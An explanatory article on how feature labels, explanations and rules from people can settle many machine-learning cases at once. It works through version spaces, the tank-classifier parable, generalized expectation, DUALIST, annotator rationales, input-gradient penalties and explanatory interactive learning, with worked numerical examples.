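# Feature-level and rule-level human feedback: settling many future cases with one answer

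## What a label, a feature and a rule each tell a learner

Machine-learning systems learn what people want largely from examples. A person gives a verdict on a case, such as an email, a photograph or a chatbot's reply, and the system adjusts so that its own verdicts match on that case and, ideally, on similar ones. A verdict on a single case is an *instance label*. Feature-level and rule-level feedback consists of *abstract answers*, which cover many cases at once. The person says which properties matter, gives the reason for a judgment, or says what to do whenever some condition holds.

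Feature-level and rule-level answers are useful if they save people time, because a system in use keeps encountering cases that nobody has labelled. If one sentence settles a thousand of these cases, the *query load*, meaning the total number of questions people must answer or the time the answers take, might stay manageable. Two recurring questions are whether such answers do lower the query load and whether the learner interprets them as the person intended. The second matters because one misinterpreted sentence can settle all thousand cases wrongly.

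### Hypotheses, disagreement and active learning

A *hypothesis* here is one candidate account of what the person wants. It assigns a label to every case, including unseen ones. When the person labels a case, every hypothesis that assigns that case a different label is ruled out. The *version space* is the set of hypotheses that still fit everything the person has said.

Two hypotheses in the version space agree on every past case by definition, but they may give different verdicts on a new one. This is called *disagreement*. Cases where it occurs are worth asking about because any answer rules out at least one hypothesis. When all the remaining hypotheses agree on a case, asking about it teaches the learner nothing, provided the right hypothesis is among them (a condition that will matter below).

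Active learning builds on this idea by letting the learner choose which cases a person should label. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) gives an example with 400 points from two overlapping clouds. A classifier trained on 30 randomly chosen labels got 70% of the remaining points right, while one trained on 30 labels chosen close to its dividing line got 90%. On the real task of telling baseball postings from hockey postings, accuracy after 30 labels was 81% when the learner chose the cases and 73% when they were chosen at random. The simplest strategy, uncertainty sampling, picks the case whose label a single model predicts with the least confidence. Query by committee trains several models on the same labels and picks the case on which their predictions differ most. The committee stands in for the version space, which is usually far too large to write down.

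In most of this work a question has only one possible form: here is a case, what is your verdict?

### The tank classifier

In a much-repeated parable, an army wants a neural network that detects camouflaged tanks in a forest. The network does very well on the photographs, including those the researchers held back for testing. Then someone notices that the photographers took all the tank pictures on sunny days and all the empty-forest pictures on cloudy ones. The network has learned to detect the weather, or just the brightness of the image, instead of tanks.

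The tank story is probably untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions, which contradict one another on whether the tank photos were taken in sunny or cloudy weather and on whether the task was to tell tanks from trees or Soviet tanks from American ones. None leads back to a primary source. The most likely origin is a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin at a meeting in the 1960s. In an email that appears in the LessWrong post *machine learning and unintended consequences*, Fredkin recalls standing up after a talk on tank detection to point out that one picture was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy day.

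Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), use the parable to introduce a problem they call *inductive ambiguity identification*. The task is to build a system that detects when its training data leave the verdict on a new case badly under-determined, and asks its user only then. They also repeat a story from the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory had prepared microscope slides of different bugs on different days. A classifier sorted the bugs very accurately by using the size of the bubbles in the slides. A talk on the same agenda, MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, gives the example of a training set of house cats and dogs, which doesn't settle whether a wild cat counts as a cat.

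Active learning already offers one remedy. The learner keeps both "tank type" and "brightness" as hypotheses, finds a picture for which they predict different labels, such as an American tank in sunshine, and asks for the label. (The KWIK framework, short for "knows what it knows", goes further and lets the learner answer only where the remaining hypotheses agree.) But the learner must have both hypotheses to begin with. Taylor and colleagues note that a Bayesian classifier, which keeps a probability for each possibility, could become unsure about the right pictures by itself if it had a variable for how much light levels matter. They add that having the right variables is quite difficult in practice.

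### Precise answers about the wrong concept

Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives an example of this in which a learner is taught the concept "tank". Brightness is a much simpler concept, so the learner will probably arrive at it first. Suppose it then looks for the edge of its concept, as active-learning textbooks recommend, by showing the user random fields of pixels at intermediate brightness. The user has no idea what is going on and answers "not tanks" each time. The learner soon concludes that only quite sunny levels of light count as tanks.

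In version-space terms, each of this learner's hypotheses is a cut-off on a brightness scale. Each label can halve the range where the cut-off might lie, so ten labels can narrow it to about a thousandth of the scale. No label can make the learner stop using brightness, because none of its hypotheses is about tanks. The user has answered every question correctly and still has no hint of what is wrong. The strange pixel fields are also realistic. Settles recounts a 1992 experiment by Lang and Baum in which a learner generated images of handwritten characters for people to label, and many of the images contained no recognisable symbol.

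A person looking at the original photographs would instead ask, "Do you mean tanks, sunny days or bright pictures?" Arbital proposes that learners similarly notice when more than one plausible idea describes the boundary, before working out exactly where it runs. It offers suggestions but no finished algorithm. One suggestion is to block the concept the learner has already found and see whether the same data will support a substantially different one.

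The strength of this objection depends on whether the right idea is in the version space. If it is, the learner can find a picture on which the tank and brightness hypotheses disagree and ask for an ordinary label. MIRI concedes that a learner's hypotheses realistically won't include the true account of the world.

*Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence for a version of the problem. It starts from photographs in which most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. A classifier trained on them learns the background. It confidently mislabels a water bird on land, so uncertainty sampling skips the pictures that would correct it. The paper measures the effect on images of digits where colour was correlated with the answer in 90% of the pool and the correlation was reversed in the other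 10%. When the most uncertain images were chosen for labelling, the classifier took about 350 labels to reach 60% accuracy on the group it classified worst, and never reached 80%. The paper's own method first uses metadata to choose a source of images, favouring the one on which the model is least certain on average. It needed about 67 labels to reach 60% and 427 to reach 80%.

Label queries did eventually reduce the learner's reliance on colour, but they required about five times as much feedback. The advantage came from information about whole groups of images, and it shrank as the researchers mixed the groups together.

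Language models can show the same unhelpful confidence. In experiments reported in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), coding models wrote ten programs for each Python task from an underspecified description. For 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and benchmark variant, all ten programs behaved identically, so comparing them did not show that the description was incomplete.

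The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted, in a comment on the Arbital page, that noticing the ambiguity is the hard part. He argued that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a human would say about two rival classifications, so the problem is more one of motivation than of inductive ability. Later results partly support this view. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten language models 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. When told to judge ambiguity, most models flagged roughly 60–80% of the ambiguous questions, though they also flagged many clear ones. When simply told to answer, even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. The models were of the GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 generation, so the exact rates are dated.

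### Too many things to ask about

A learner that looks for neglected distinctions has a different problem. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines a system that learns what people value from examples of good and bad outcomes. The examples include happy people and suffering people, but no animatronic figures that imitate happiness, because nobody thought they needed to be included. To be safe, the system has to find the dimensions its data don't cover and ask about them.

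Nearly all such dimensions are trivial. Soares pictures the system spending its first week on questions about wind patterns and its second on differences in elevation, and asking whether brains are necessary only "long after the programmers lost interest". The wind questions are valid by the version-space standard, since the data leave open whether people care about wind. But the system can't tell which gaps people would find important. With a thousand open dimensions and no ranking among them, it would need about five hundred questions on average to reach the one that matters.

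Soares suggests studying how humans learn concepts from very few examples, or looking for a compact test of which ambiguities matter, but leaves the problem open. Abstract answers partly help. "Nothing about the landscape matters" settles the questions about wind and elevation together, along with many the system had not yet reached.

### Eight hypotheses, three labels and a sentence

A small example lets us count the difference. Each photograph has three yes/no features: whether it contains a tank, whether the day was sunny, and whether the image is bright. Sun and brightness usually go together, but a long exposure can make a cloudy scene bright. The learner considers eight hypotheses, one for each possible list of these features. Under each one, the answer is "tank" if the photograph has every feature on the list.

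The training photographs show tanks on bright, sunny days and empty forest on dim, cloudy ones. They rule out only the hypothesis with an empty list, which would label every photograph "tank", leaving seven. The table shows how each of three possible replies, taken separately, would affect those seven.

| Features required for "tank" | Label "not tank" for a bright, cloudy scene without a tank | Label "tank" for a dim, sunny scene with a tank | "Weather and brightness do not matter" |
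|---|---|---|---|
| None | already gone | already gone | already gone |
| Tank | stays | stays | stays |
| Sunny | stays | stays | removed |
| Bright | removed | removed | removed |
| Tank, sunny | stays | stays | removed |
| Tank, bright | stays | removed | removed |
| Sunny, bright | stays | removed | removed |
| Tank, sunny, bright | stays | removed | removed |

The label for the empty scene removes one hypothesis, the label for the dim tank removes four, and the sentence removes six.

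One photograph, of a tank on a dim, cloudy day, would work as well as the sentence, because the label "tank" removes the same six hypotheses. But a learner that prefers cases where its hypotheses split evenly would not ask for this label first. Six of the seven hypotheses predict "not tank", so the case looks nearly settled.

The gap widens once the learner considers more than simple lists. Three yes/no features make eight kinds of photograph, and there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign a verdict to each kind. The two kinds in the training set leave 64 of these. Each label for a new kind halves that number, so the learner needs six more labels to get down to one hypothesis. The sentence "Weather and brightness do not matter" cuts the 64 to one by itself. With ten features there are 1,024 kinds of photograph, and the learner would need 1,022 more labels, but one sentence dismissing the nine irrelevant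 features would still be enough. Real learners favour simple hypotheses and need far fewer labels than this, so these figures are an upper limit on how many labels a sentence can save.

### Four kinds of answer

The same 64 hypotheses give a rough measure of what each kind of answer is worth.

An *instance label* ("this one is a tank") leaves 32.

A *feature label* is a person's statement that a feature points to a certain verdict. In an example from Settles, the word "puck" in a posting points to hockey, perhaps 95% of the time. A tendency like this makes some hypotheses more probable and others less, but rules none out. "Weather and brightness do not matter" is a negative feature label, a statement that certain features don't point to any verdict. It rules out so many hypotheses only because in the example it is assumed to have no exceptions.

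An *explanation* is a reason given with a verdict, such as a sentence or a circle drawn around part of the image. Suppose a person labels a bright, cloudy photograph "tank, because of the tank behind the trees". On a narrow reading, the same scene without the tank would have got the opposite verdict, which leaves 16 hypotheses. On a broader reading, a tank is always enough to justify the label, which leaves 8. The person may never have considered which reading they meant.

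A *rule* states what to do in every case that meets a condition. "Whenever there is a tank, answer 'tank'" also leaves 8. The doubt here is about the rule's *scope*, the cases the person means it to cover. A photograph of a toy tank on a desk fits the wording but may well fall outside the scope.

An answer that conveys more thus leaves more for the learner to interpret. *Show or Tell?* (2020), which compares demonstration with explanation when teacher and learner perceive a situation differently, points to a similar trade-off in human teaching. It found demonstration robust but nonspecific, because the learner has to work out the reason behind the act. Language conveyed more precise information when it succeeded, but the teacher had to guess what the learner was missing.

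Some concepts may be impossible to put into words, at least for today's models. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) had one language model label texts according to a written concept. A second model saw only the labelled texts and tried to describe the concept, and the researchers compared the labels that the two descriptions produced on new texts. Across about 1,200 concepts, the second model did well on those that depend on local patterns, such as a joke ending in surprise. On concepts tied to identity and social groups, such as "comic voice", performance seemed to reach a limit that larger models did not raise, and adding examples to the description gave only limited help. Yet people agreed with one another at moderate to high rates on 76% of the concepts that the models failed to convey. A person can therefore judge cases consistently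 without being able to state the standard in words that would convey it to a model.

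## Labelling features instead of examples

Labelling a feature is easier for a person than writing a definition. Someone labelling apartment adverts doesn't have to define contact information, only notice that the word "call" usually appears in the contact details. But a standard classifier can't train directly on "the word 'call' indicates contact", because that statement doesn't label any particular advert.

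Most early methods applied the statement by giving the label to texts that contained the word, then trained on those texts as usual. This treats a tendency as true of every text containing the word, and it is awkward when a word points to two labels. *Learning from Labeled Features using Generalized Expectation Criteria* (Druck, Mann and McCallum, 2008) instead put the statement directly into the quantity that training optimises. *Generalized Expectation Criteria for Semi-Supervised Learning of Conditional Random Fields* (Mann and McCallum, 2008) did the same for models that label a text word by word. *Active Learning by Labeling Features* (Druck, Settles and McCallum, 2009) added a method for choosing which words to ask about.

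### From a word to a target

A *generalized expectation criterion* is a term in the training objective that scores the model's average predictions. In the 2009 system, a person marks a word with every label it indicates. The chosen labels share the target probability equally, and every other label gets zero. "Call" was marked only as contact, so its target is 1 for contact. One user marked "included" as both utilities and features (the apartment's amenities), so its target is one half for each.

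The system then looks up every place where the word occurs in unlabelled text and averages the model's predictions there. Write T(y) for the target probability of label y and P(y) for the model's average. The penalty is

Σ T(y) · log( T(y) / P(y) ), summed over the labels y.

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the average matches the target and grows as the average moves away from it. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the sum of this penalty over all the labelled words and a second penalty for large weights.

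A two-label target leaves room for exceptions because only the average counts. If "included" occurs four times, the model can meet its target by splitting the probability evenly between utilities and features each time, or by confidently assigning two occurrences to each label. A one-label target is stricter, since the penalty for "call" reaches zero only when the model labels every occurrence as contact, including the one in "a place to call home". The 2008 method relaxed this by giving the chosen labels 90% of the probability and spreading the rest over the others. The 2009 version gave zero probability to the other labels because zeros make the computation faster, and Druck and colleagues found no significant effect on final accuracy.

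### How the answer reaches other words

A small example shows what one label does. Take four scraps of unlabelled text:

1. "call Dave"
2. "call for appointment"
3. "showings by appointment"
4. "garage parking"

Suppose the model is a simple classifier with two labels, contact and other. It adds up one weight per word, ignoring "for" and "by", and converts the sum into a probability of contact. All weights start at zero, so every scrap has a 0.5 probability of contact. A person then says that "call" indicates contact. "Call" occurs in the first two scraps, where the average prediction is 0.5 and the target is 1, so the penalty is log(1/0.5), or 0.69.

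To reduce it, training moves each weight in proportion to the product of two quantities. The first is T(y)/P(y), here 1/0.5 = 2, which is large when the model falls well short of the target. The second is the covariance, under the model's current predictions, between the word's contribution and the label "contact" in the places where "call" occurs. This covariance is 0.25 for "call" itself, 0.125 for "appointment" and "Dave", which each appear in only one of the two scraps, and zero for "parking". The weight for "call" therefore moves twice as far as the weights for "appointment" and "Dave", and the weight for "parking" does not move.

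After a step of size two, "call" has a weight of 1, while "appointment" and "Dave" each have 0.5. The model now gives the first two scraps an 82% probability of contact, and the penalty drops to 0.20. The third scrap's probability has risen from 50% to 62%, although it doesn't contain "call" and nobody has said anything about appointments.

This is how one answer can settle cases that don't contain the labelled feature. The same process can also cause errors, since "Dave" gained as much as "appointment" did. In a real collection of adverts, "appointment" would often appear near "call" and "Dave" would not, so the name would gain very little. But if advertisers regularly put the parking space next to the phone number, "parking" would become increasingly associated with contact until somebody labelled it as well.

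The penalty on large weights encourages this spreading. It grows with the square of each weight, so a single weight of 2 has a penalty of 4, while two weights of 1 have a total penalty of 2. In a document containing both "puck" and "goal", either arrangement adds the same amount to the score for hockey, so training results in the one with the smaller penalty. Without the penalty, many solutions would be equally good, because there are far more weights than labelled words.

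For adverts, the model is a conditional random field, which also uses the labels of neighbouring words. The same covariance lets the model learn which fields tend to follow which, even though the person has mentioned only single words and single labels.

### Choosing the next word

The 2009 algorithm works in rounds. The system trains the model on the features labelled so far, scores the remaining candidates and shows the person the one with the highest score. The person either labels it or skips it, and the system deducts the time this took from the round's budget. When the budget runs out, the system retrains the model and starts a new round. Skipping matters more here than with ordinary examples because a feature such as the word "the" may have no correct label, whereas every word in an advert has a correct field.

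Ideally the system would ask whichever question reduces the model's uncertainty most on average over the possible answers. That would mean retraining the model for each possible answer to each possible question, which takes far too long. Druck and colleagues use a substitute based on entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's probabilities are at one position in the text. It is zero when the model is certain. Adding up the entropies wherever a word occurs gives the word's total uncertainty, which favours very common words. Dividing by the number of occurrences gives the mean, which favours very rare ones. The compromise is *weighted uncertainty*:

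score = log(number of occurrences) × mean entropy at those occurrences.

Three invented words show the difference.

| Word | Occurrences | Mean entropy | Total uncertainty | Weighted uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, mostly clear | 1,000 | 0.3 | 300 | 2.1 |
| Less common, unclear | 20 | 1.0 | 20 | 3.0 |
| Seen once, very unclear | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Ranking by total uncertainty would select the first word, and ranking by mean uncertainty would select the third. Ranking by weighted uncertainty selects the second, where an answer would resolve twenty uncertain occurrences.

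Scoring a word by the entropy of the model's average prediction for it looks more direct, but fails. This score measures how unsure the model is about what the word indicates. Suppose "the" occurs once each in the fields for rent, contact, utilities and features, and the model labels all four places correctly and confidently. The average is a quarter for each field, so its entropy is about as high as it can be, yet there is nothing to clear up and no useful label to give. The word scores highly because it doesn't distinguish one label from another. Weighted uncertainty gives "the" a score of zero here.

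### Ten simulated minutes

To compare these choices at scale, Druck and colleagues simulated the person doing the labelling. They first watched real users label for ten minutes and measured an average of 4 seconds to label a feature, 2 seconds to skip one and 0.7 seconds to label a token (roughly, one word) in context. Each simulated session then ran for ten one-minute rounds. At those speeds, a session allows at most 150 feature labels or about 857 token labels. The tasks were to divide the text of 300 apartment adverts into 11 types of field and the text of 500 research references into 13, such as author and book title. The table gives the accuracy on held-out text at the end of the sessions.

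| What the simulated person labelled | Adverts | References |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, in the texts the model was least sure about | 57.9% | 83.2% |
| Features chosen at random | 64.8% | 83.7% |
| The most frequent features | 71.6% | 79.8% |
| Features with the most uncertain average | 71.6% | 79.8% |
| Features with the highest weighted uncertainty | 74.6% | 88.1% |

On adverts, labelling randomly chosen features worked better than labelling whole texts chosen by the best method. On references, the choice of features mattered more. Asking about the features with the most uncertain average gave the same result as asking about the most frequent ones, and both did worse than asking at random. Labelling all 2,540 tokens in 22 adverts gives an accuracy of 66.1% and would take about half an hour at 0.7 seconds per token.

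These results favour feature labels in one respect, because the simulated person was an *oracle*, a program with access to the correct labels of all the text. It answered using the true frequency of each word in each field, skipping words whose occurrences were too spread out and otherwise giving the most common field plus any other at least half as common. A real person has to guess these frequencies from knowledge of the language and of apartment adverts. The oracle for token labels also made no errors, but that is more realistic because a person labelling tokens can read the advert.

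Three real users then tried both ways of labelling, one on adverts and two on references, with five two-minute rounds for each. All three got better results from labelling features than from labelling whole texts. A second interface showed related words in groups of five so that users could scan many at once. It improved results for both users who worked on references and slightly worsened them for the one on adverts, who also complained that the field definitions were imprecise. Retraining took several minutes between rounds, but users could do something else during that time.

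### How well people judge words

Three users are too few to tell us much about people in general, but other studies had looked at the same question. *Active Learning with Feedback on Features and Instances* (Raghavan, Madani and Jones, 2006) first tested how much feature feedback could help, then whether people could supply it. When an oracle pointed out the most predictive words, a text classifier did better than with ordinary active learning. According to Druck, Mann and McCallum's summary, the human subjects gave accurate information about features and took five times as long to label a document as to label a feature. In the 2008 experiments with human annotators, the ratio was 3.7. When the task was to distinguish newsgroup postings about IBM computers from postings about Macs, one minute of labelling words gave 80% accuracy and ten minutes of labelling documents gave 77%.

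*Closing the Loop* (Settles, 2011) describes DUALIST, a tool that lets people label both documents and words. Documents appear on one side of the screen. The other side has a column of suggested words for each label, with a box for adding words the system hasn't suggested. Because the suggestions are grouped by label, someone thinking about baseball can go through "plate", "pitcher" and "bases" without changing subject.

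DUALIST uses a simpler mechanism than generalized expectation. Its classifier, naive Bayes, estimates how often each word occurs under each label by counting, and starts every count at 1 so that no word has zero probability. When a person labels a word, DUALIST adds 50 imaginary occurrences to the word's count for that label. Suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 words and nobody has labelled any documents. Labelling "puck" as hockey raises its estimated share of hockey text from 1 in 1,000 to 51 in 1,050, while its share of baseball text stays at 1 in 1,000. A posting containing only the word "puck" would then have a 98% probability of being about hockey. The classifier then provisionally labels all the unlabelled documents and recounts the words, giving each of these documents a tenth of the weight of one labelled by a person. Through the recount, the label for "puck" also affects the estimates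 for "goal" and "goalie", as it does through the covariance in generalized expectation.

Retraining usually takes a fraction of a second, so the tool is practical to use live. With ten oracle-chosen words per label, DUALIST's method scored 96.9% on baseball against hockey, while generalized expectation scored 49.9%, about chance. Generalized expectation also scored only 50.5% on Macs against PCs. The 2008 study reported 80% on what appears to be the same task, so the method may be sensitive to how it is set up or to which words it gets. Settles also found that generalized expectation was often more accurate than DUALIST's method with more than 30 labelled words per label.

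Five members of Settles's research group then used DUALIST for six minutes on each of three tasks. They took 3.2 seconds on average to label a word and 10.8 to label a document. In 13 of the 15 trials, accuracy rose faster when people could label both words and documents than when they could label only documents. In one exception, the user had labelled just four words. In the other, a user sorting university web pages found the words for course pages easiest and gave that category 71% of his feature labels. Some were doubtful, such as "instructor", which could equally well indicate a faculty page. Each label was defensible on its own, but the imbalance between them biased the classifier towards calling pages courses.

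People mostly labelled words for the first three minutes and documents for the last three. Settles suggests that they had run out of obvious words. His simulations are consistent with this. On a collection of news articles, increasing the number of labelled words from 10 to 100 made the classifier worse, because the oracle had to keep answering after the informative words were gone. It labelled "south" as a sign of company acquisitions and "proven" as a sign of gold. If this holds generally, the small number of questions about words is partly a limitation, because a task has only so many words that a person can label with confidence, and people still have to judge individual cases to settle the rest.

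### When a sensible choice makes things worse

In all these studies the learner began with very few labels or none. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, asked 25 people with machine-learning experience to improve a classifier that had already been trained on 400 film reviews to tell positive from negative. Each participant judged whether each of 56 informative words was relevant. The system then deleted the words they called irrelevant and retrained their model.

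For each word, participants saw ten snippets from reviews and the model's F1 scores with and without the word, measured on a fixed set of 100 reviews. F1 combines the share of the model's positive predictions that are right with the share of positive reviews it finds. Over the session, the average score on those 100 reviews rose from 0.767 to 0.807, but on 2,500 reviews that participants never saw, it fell from 0.774 to 0.763. The fall was not statistically significant, so the safer conclusion is that the participants' work made no reliable difference and the improvement they saw on screen didn't carry over to other reviews.

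Participants relied mainly on their own sense of a word. Its emotional strength influenced their decisions about three times as much as its score did. On average they deleted 28.3 of the 56 words, and the scores also suggested deleting 14.2 of those, or 50%. This is barely above the 46% expected if they had ignored the scores, which suggested deleting 25.8 of the 56 words. A group of 100 online workers relied on intuition in the same way when shown made-up scores, including one implying that a model would do far better without the word "amazing".

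A word's usual meaning can suggest the wrong label for a particular set of texts. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) give the example of "problems", which predicts a positive verdict in product reviews, presumably because satisfied buyers write that they had no problems. An annotator would very likely label the word negative. Generalized expectation would then push the average prediction across reviews containing "problems" towards negative, and would push the words that tend to accompany it the same way.

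To find out when such feedback helps, Wu and colleagues simulated 97,200 sessions with different data, algorithms and ways of deciding. Changing features helped on average with 500 labelled examples, made no reliable difference with 1,000 and did harm with 5,000. This largely reconciles their results with the earlier ones, because the gains that Raghavan and colleagues reported came from classifiers with at most 50 labelled documents. A word label gives such a classifier information it can't get from so few examples. A classifier with thousands of examples can already estimate what "problems" indicates better than a person can.

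The answers also differed in kind, since Druck's users said what a word indicates, whereas Wu's participants said that a word doesn't matter. In the tank example, one answer of the second kind dismissed every irrelevant feature at once. Wu's participants deleted only about 28 of some 6,460 features, and many of those left probably carried much the same information. The system also applied each deletion as a strict rule. Wu and colleagues suggest treating such decisions as uncertain evidence, which is closer to what generalized expectation does. They also cite a user study by Das and others in which labels from ordinary users produced a smaller gain than idealised ones, so treating answers less strictly doesn't remove the problem.

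### After readable features

Labelling features only works if people can read the model's features. As text classifiers moved from word counts to neural networks, their inputs became long lists of learned numbers, and people could no longer adjust the weight of a single word such as "puck".

One way round this is to use feature labels to clean the training data rather than change the model. Sterckx, Demeester and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge Base Population using Semantic Label Propagation*, trained systems to extract facts such as where someone was born. To get examples with little effort, they took pairs already listed in a database, such as Barack Obama and the United States, and collected sentences mentioning both. Many of these sentences are not about birth, so a person labelled grammatical patterns linking the two names, and the system kept the sentences whose pattern expressed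 the right relation. It then used learned vectors to find other sentences with a similar meaning. This took about five minutes of labelling per relation, whereas the best system in a 2014 competition on the same kind of task used 100,000 hand-labelled features.

Sterckx and colleagues reversed uncertainty sampling by asking people about the patterns the model was most certain of. They reasoned that a model is often uncertain about a pattern because the pattern is weak evidence for or against the relation, whereas a confident mistake in noisy data may have corrupted many examples at once.

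A newer line of work looks for readable features inside the network. Single neurons are poor candidates because many of them respond to several unrelated things. As *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) explains, the likely reason is that networks represent more features than they have neurons, each as a combination of many neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate them. It is a second, smaller model that takes the numbers x from one layer of the network, re-expresses them as a much longer list f(x), and reconstructs x from that list. Training minimises

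‖x − reconstruction‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is the sum of the sizes of the entries in f(x), multiplied by a constant λ, and it keeps most entries at zero. The few nonzero entries often correspond to something recognisable, such as a particular word or grammatical structure.

A person can then give a negative feature label to part of a network. Samuel Marks and colleagues proposed a method for this called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). A person inspects the features a classifier relies on and picks out those that shouldn't matter, and the system switches them off. Suppose a classifier guesses people's professions from their biographies, and most of the nurses in its training data are women. The person would pick out the features that respond to "she" and to women's names.

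Later evaluations have tended to remove the human judge. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses an automated version of SHIFT, which trains a small classifier to predict the misleading signal, finds the features that contribute most to that prediction, sets them to zero and retrains the profession classifier. This is convenient for comparing autoencoders. But it works only when somebody already knows the misleading signal and has labelled data for it, and the owners of the tank classifier had neither. It also does not test whether a person would recognise the right features, which Wu's participants had trouble doing even though they were judging ordinary English words.

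*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes a system that shows a person an image next to an altered copy, called a counterfactual. The person decides whether to use the copy in further training or discard it. Most of the experiments replace the person with a second network, trained on data from which the researchers had removed the misleading correlation, but some use a human teacher. A control accepts or rejects copies at random, to check that any improvement comes from the teacher's judgment and not just from the extra images. The person doesn't have to name a feature or understand the network, but each answer is again a decision about a single pair of images.

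## Explanations given with a label or a preference

To judge whether a film review is favourable, a person has to read it and find the passages that show the reviewer's opinion. An *explanation* collected with the label records some of what the person found, which the label alone would lose. Giving an explanation also requires less knowledge than labelling words does, because the person only has to know what mattered in this review, not what the same words might indicate elsewhere.

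### Highlighting the evidence

In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) asked people to highlight *rationales*, the phrases in a film review that would persuade someone to see the film or avoid it. One of the researchers marked 1,800 reviews, highlighting between eight and nine phrases in each on average.

The training step turns every rationale into an extra example. The system deletes one highlighted phrase from a review and requires the classifier to be less sure of the verdict on the shortened version than on the original. Write x for the words of the original, v for the words of the shortened version, y for the verdict (+1 for a favourable review, −1 for an unfavourable one) and w for the classifier's weights, one per word. The requirement is

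y · (w·x − w·v) ≥ μ,

where μ is a margin that the researchers tuned on separate reviews. Words present in both versions cancel out. If a favourable review contains the phrase "the romance was enchanting", and "romance" and "enchanting" are the only words in it that occur nowhere else in the review, those two words must together add at least μ to the favourable score. The classifier can break the requirement at a cost, so one odd rationale doesn't dictate the result.

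Zaidan and colleagues require only that the classifier's confidence fall when a phrase given as a reason is removed, because a review with eight favourable phrases is still favourable after losing one. This interpretation of a reason is more cautious than the narrow reading in the tank example, under which the same scene without the tank would have got the opposite verdict.

With 1,600 training reviews, rationales raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, removing about a third of the errors. Three of the four annotators took 1.6 to 2.4 times as long to give a label with rationales as to give the label alone, and the fourth took 4.5 times as long. If rationales double the time, 800 reviews with them take as long as 1,600 without. Accuracy was 89.3% with the first option and 88.5% with the second, a gap that may well be chance on 200 test reviews. It seems better to explain only some of the labels.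 With rationales on half of the 1,600 reviews, accuracy was already 91.7%, and by that stage further labels without rationales were adding little.

### Marking what should not count

Rationales point to good evidence, but they don't stop a classifier from also using bad evidence, such as the sunshine in the tank photographs. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, therefore let a person mark the inputs that should not affect the verdict on a particular example, such as a patch of pixels. Training then penalises the network for being sensitive to those inputs. The measure of sensitivity is the *input gradient*, the rate at which the network's output changes when one input changes slightly. Training minimises

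−Σ y log ŷ + λ₁ Σ (A · g)² + λ₂ Σ θ².

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where ŷ is the predicted probability of a label and y is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The second term sums over every input of every example. A is 1 if the person marked that input as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and g is the gradient, with respect to that input, of the sum of the log-probabilities of all the labels. The second term has no effect for examples with no marked inputs. Ross and colleagues used a penalty instead of deleting the marked inputs because people's marks may be imprecise. The third term discourages large weights θ.

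They tested the method on images of handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. In the training images the shade of the patch indicated the digit, and in the test images it was random. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but 55% of the test images, compared with 96% when the images had no patches. When the researchers marked the patches as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to the level reached without patches.

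A second test resembles the tank problem more closely. Each image was a small grid of coloured squares, and two rules fitted every label: the four corners had the same colour, and the three squares in the top middle all had different colours. The labels therefore could not distinguish the two rules, and the network always learned the one about corners. To make it learn the other one, the researchers had to mark the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 images, or 5% of the set. When every batch of training data included some marked images, 50 marked images were enough.

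The strength of the penalty, λ₁, is hard to set. People usually try several values and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-out examples, but held-out examples from the same source contain the same misleading patches, so a model that relies on the patches can still score well. Ross and colleagues suggest raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size.

Ross and colleagues also tried doing without a person's marks, much like Arbital's proposal to block the concept a learner has already found. The system trains one network, marks the inputs it relied on most, trains a second network with a penalty for relying on them, and repeats. On the digits, the second network matched the accuracy of the version without patches. An expert could then choose among a handful of finished models, which might take a single question. They suggest stopping when accuracy falls or the networks'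 explanations no longer change. By the last round on the digits, the network had gone back to using the patches in some cases, so the expert would still have to inspect each model.

### Correcting the model's own reason

A person can mark the corner patches only if they already suspect them. Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, have the model output an explanation of its prediction so that a person can object to the reason it gives. Their method, CAIPI, chooses an informative case, as ordinary active learning does, but presents it with both the model's prediction and the explanation. The explanation comes from LIME, an existing tool that varies parts of the case, records how the prediction changes, and highlights the parts that changed it most.

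If the prediction is wrong, the person gives the right label. If both the prediction and the reason are right, the person does nothing. The new possibility is a right prediction with a wrong reason, in which case the person marks the highlighted parts that should not have counted. For each marked part, the system adds several copies of the case to the training data, changing that part at random in each copy and keeping the label the same.

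Suppose the model correctly answers "tank" but highlights the sky as its reason. The person marks the sky as irrelevant, and the system adds copies of the photograph with different skies, all labelled "tank". This follows the broader reading of the reason, that the tank is enough to justify the label whatever the weather. Because the correction consists of ordinary training examples, it works with any kind of model.

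Teso and Kersting tried the method on images of clothing with the same sort of misleading patches. Test accuracy was 48% without corrections, 82% with one altered copy of each training image, and 86% with five. Ross's penalty gave 85%. But a program supplied error-free corrections for every training image, so the results show how well the method can use corrections, not how many a person would have to make.

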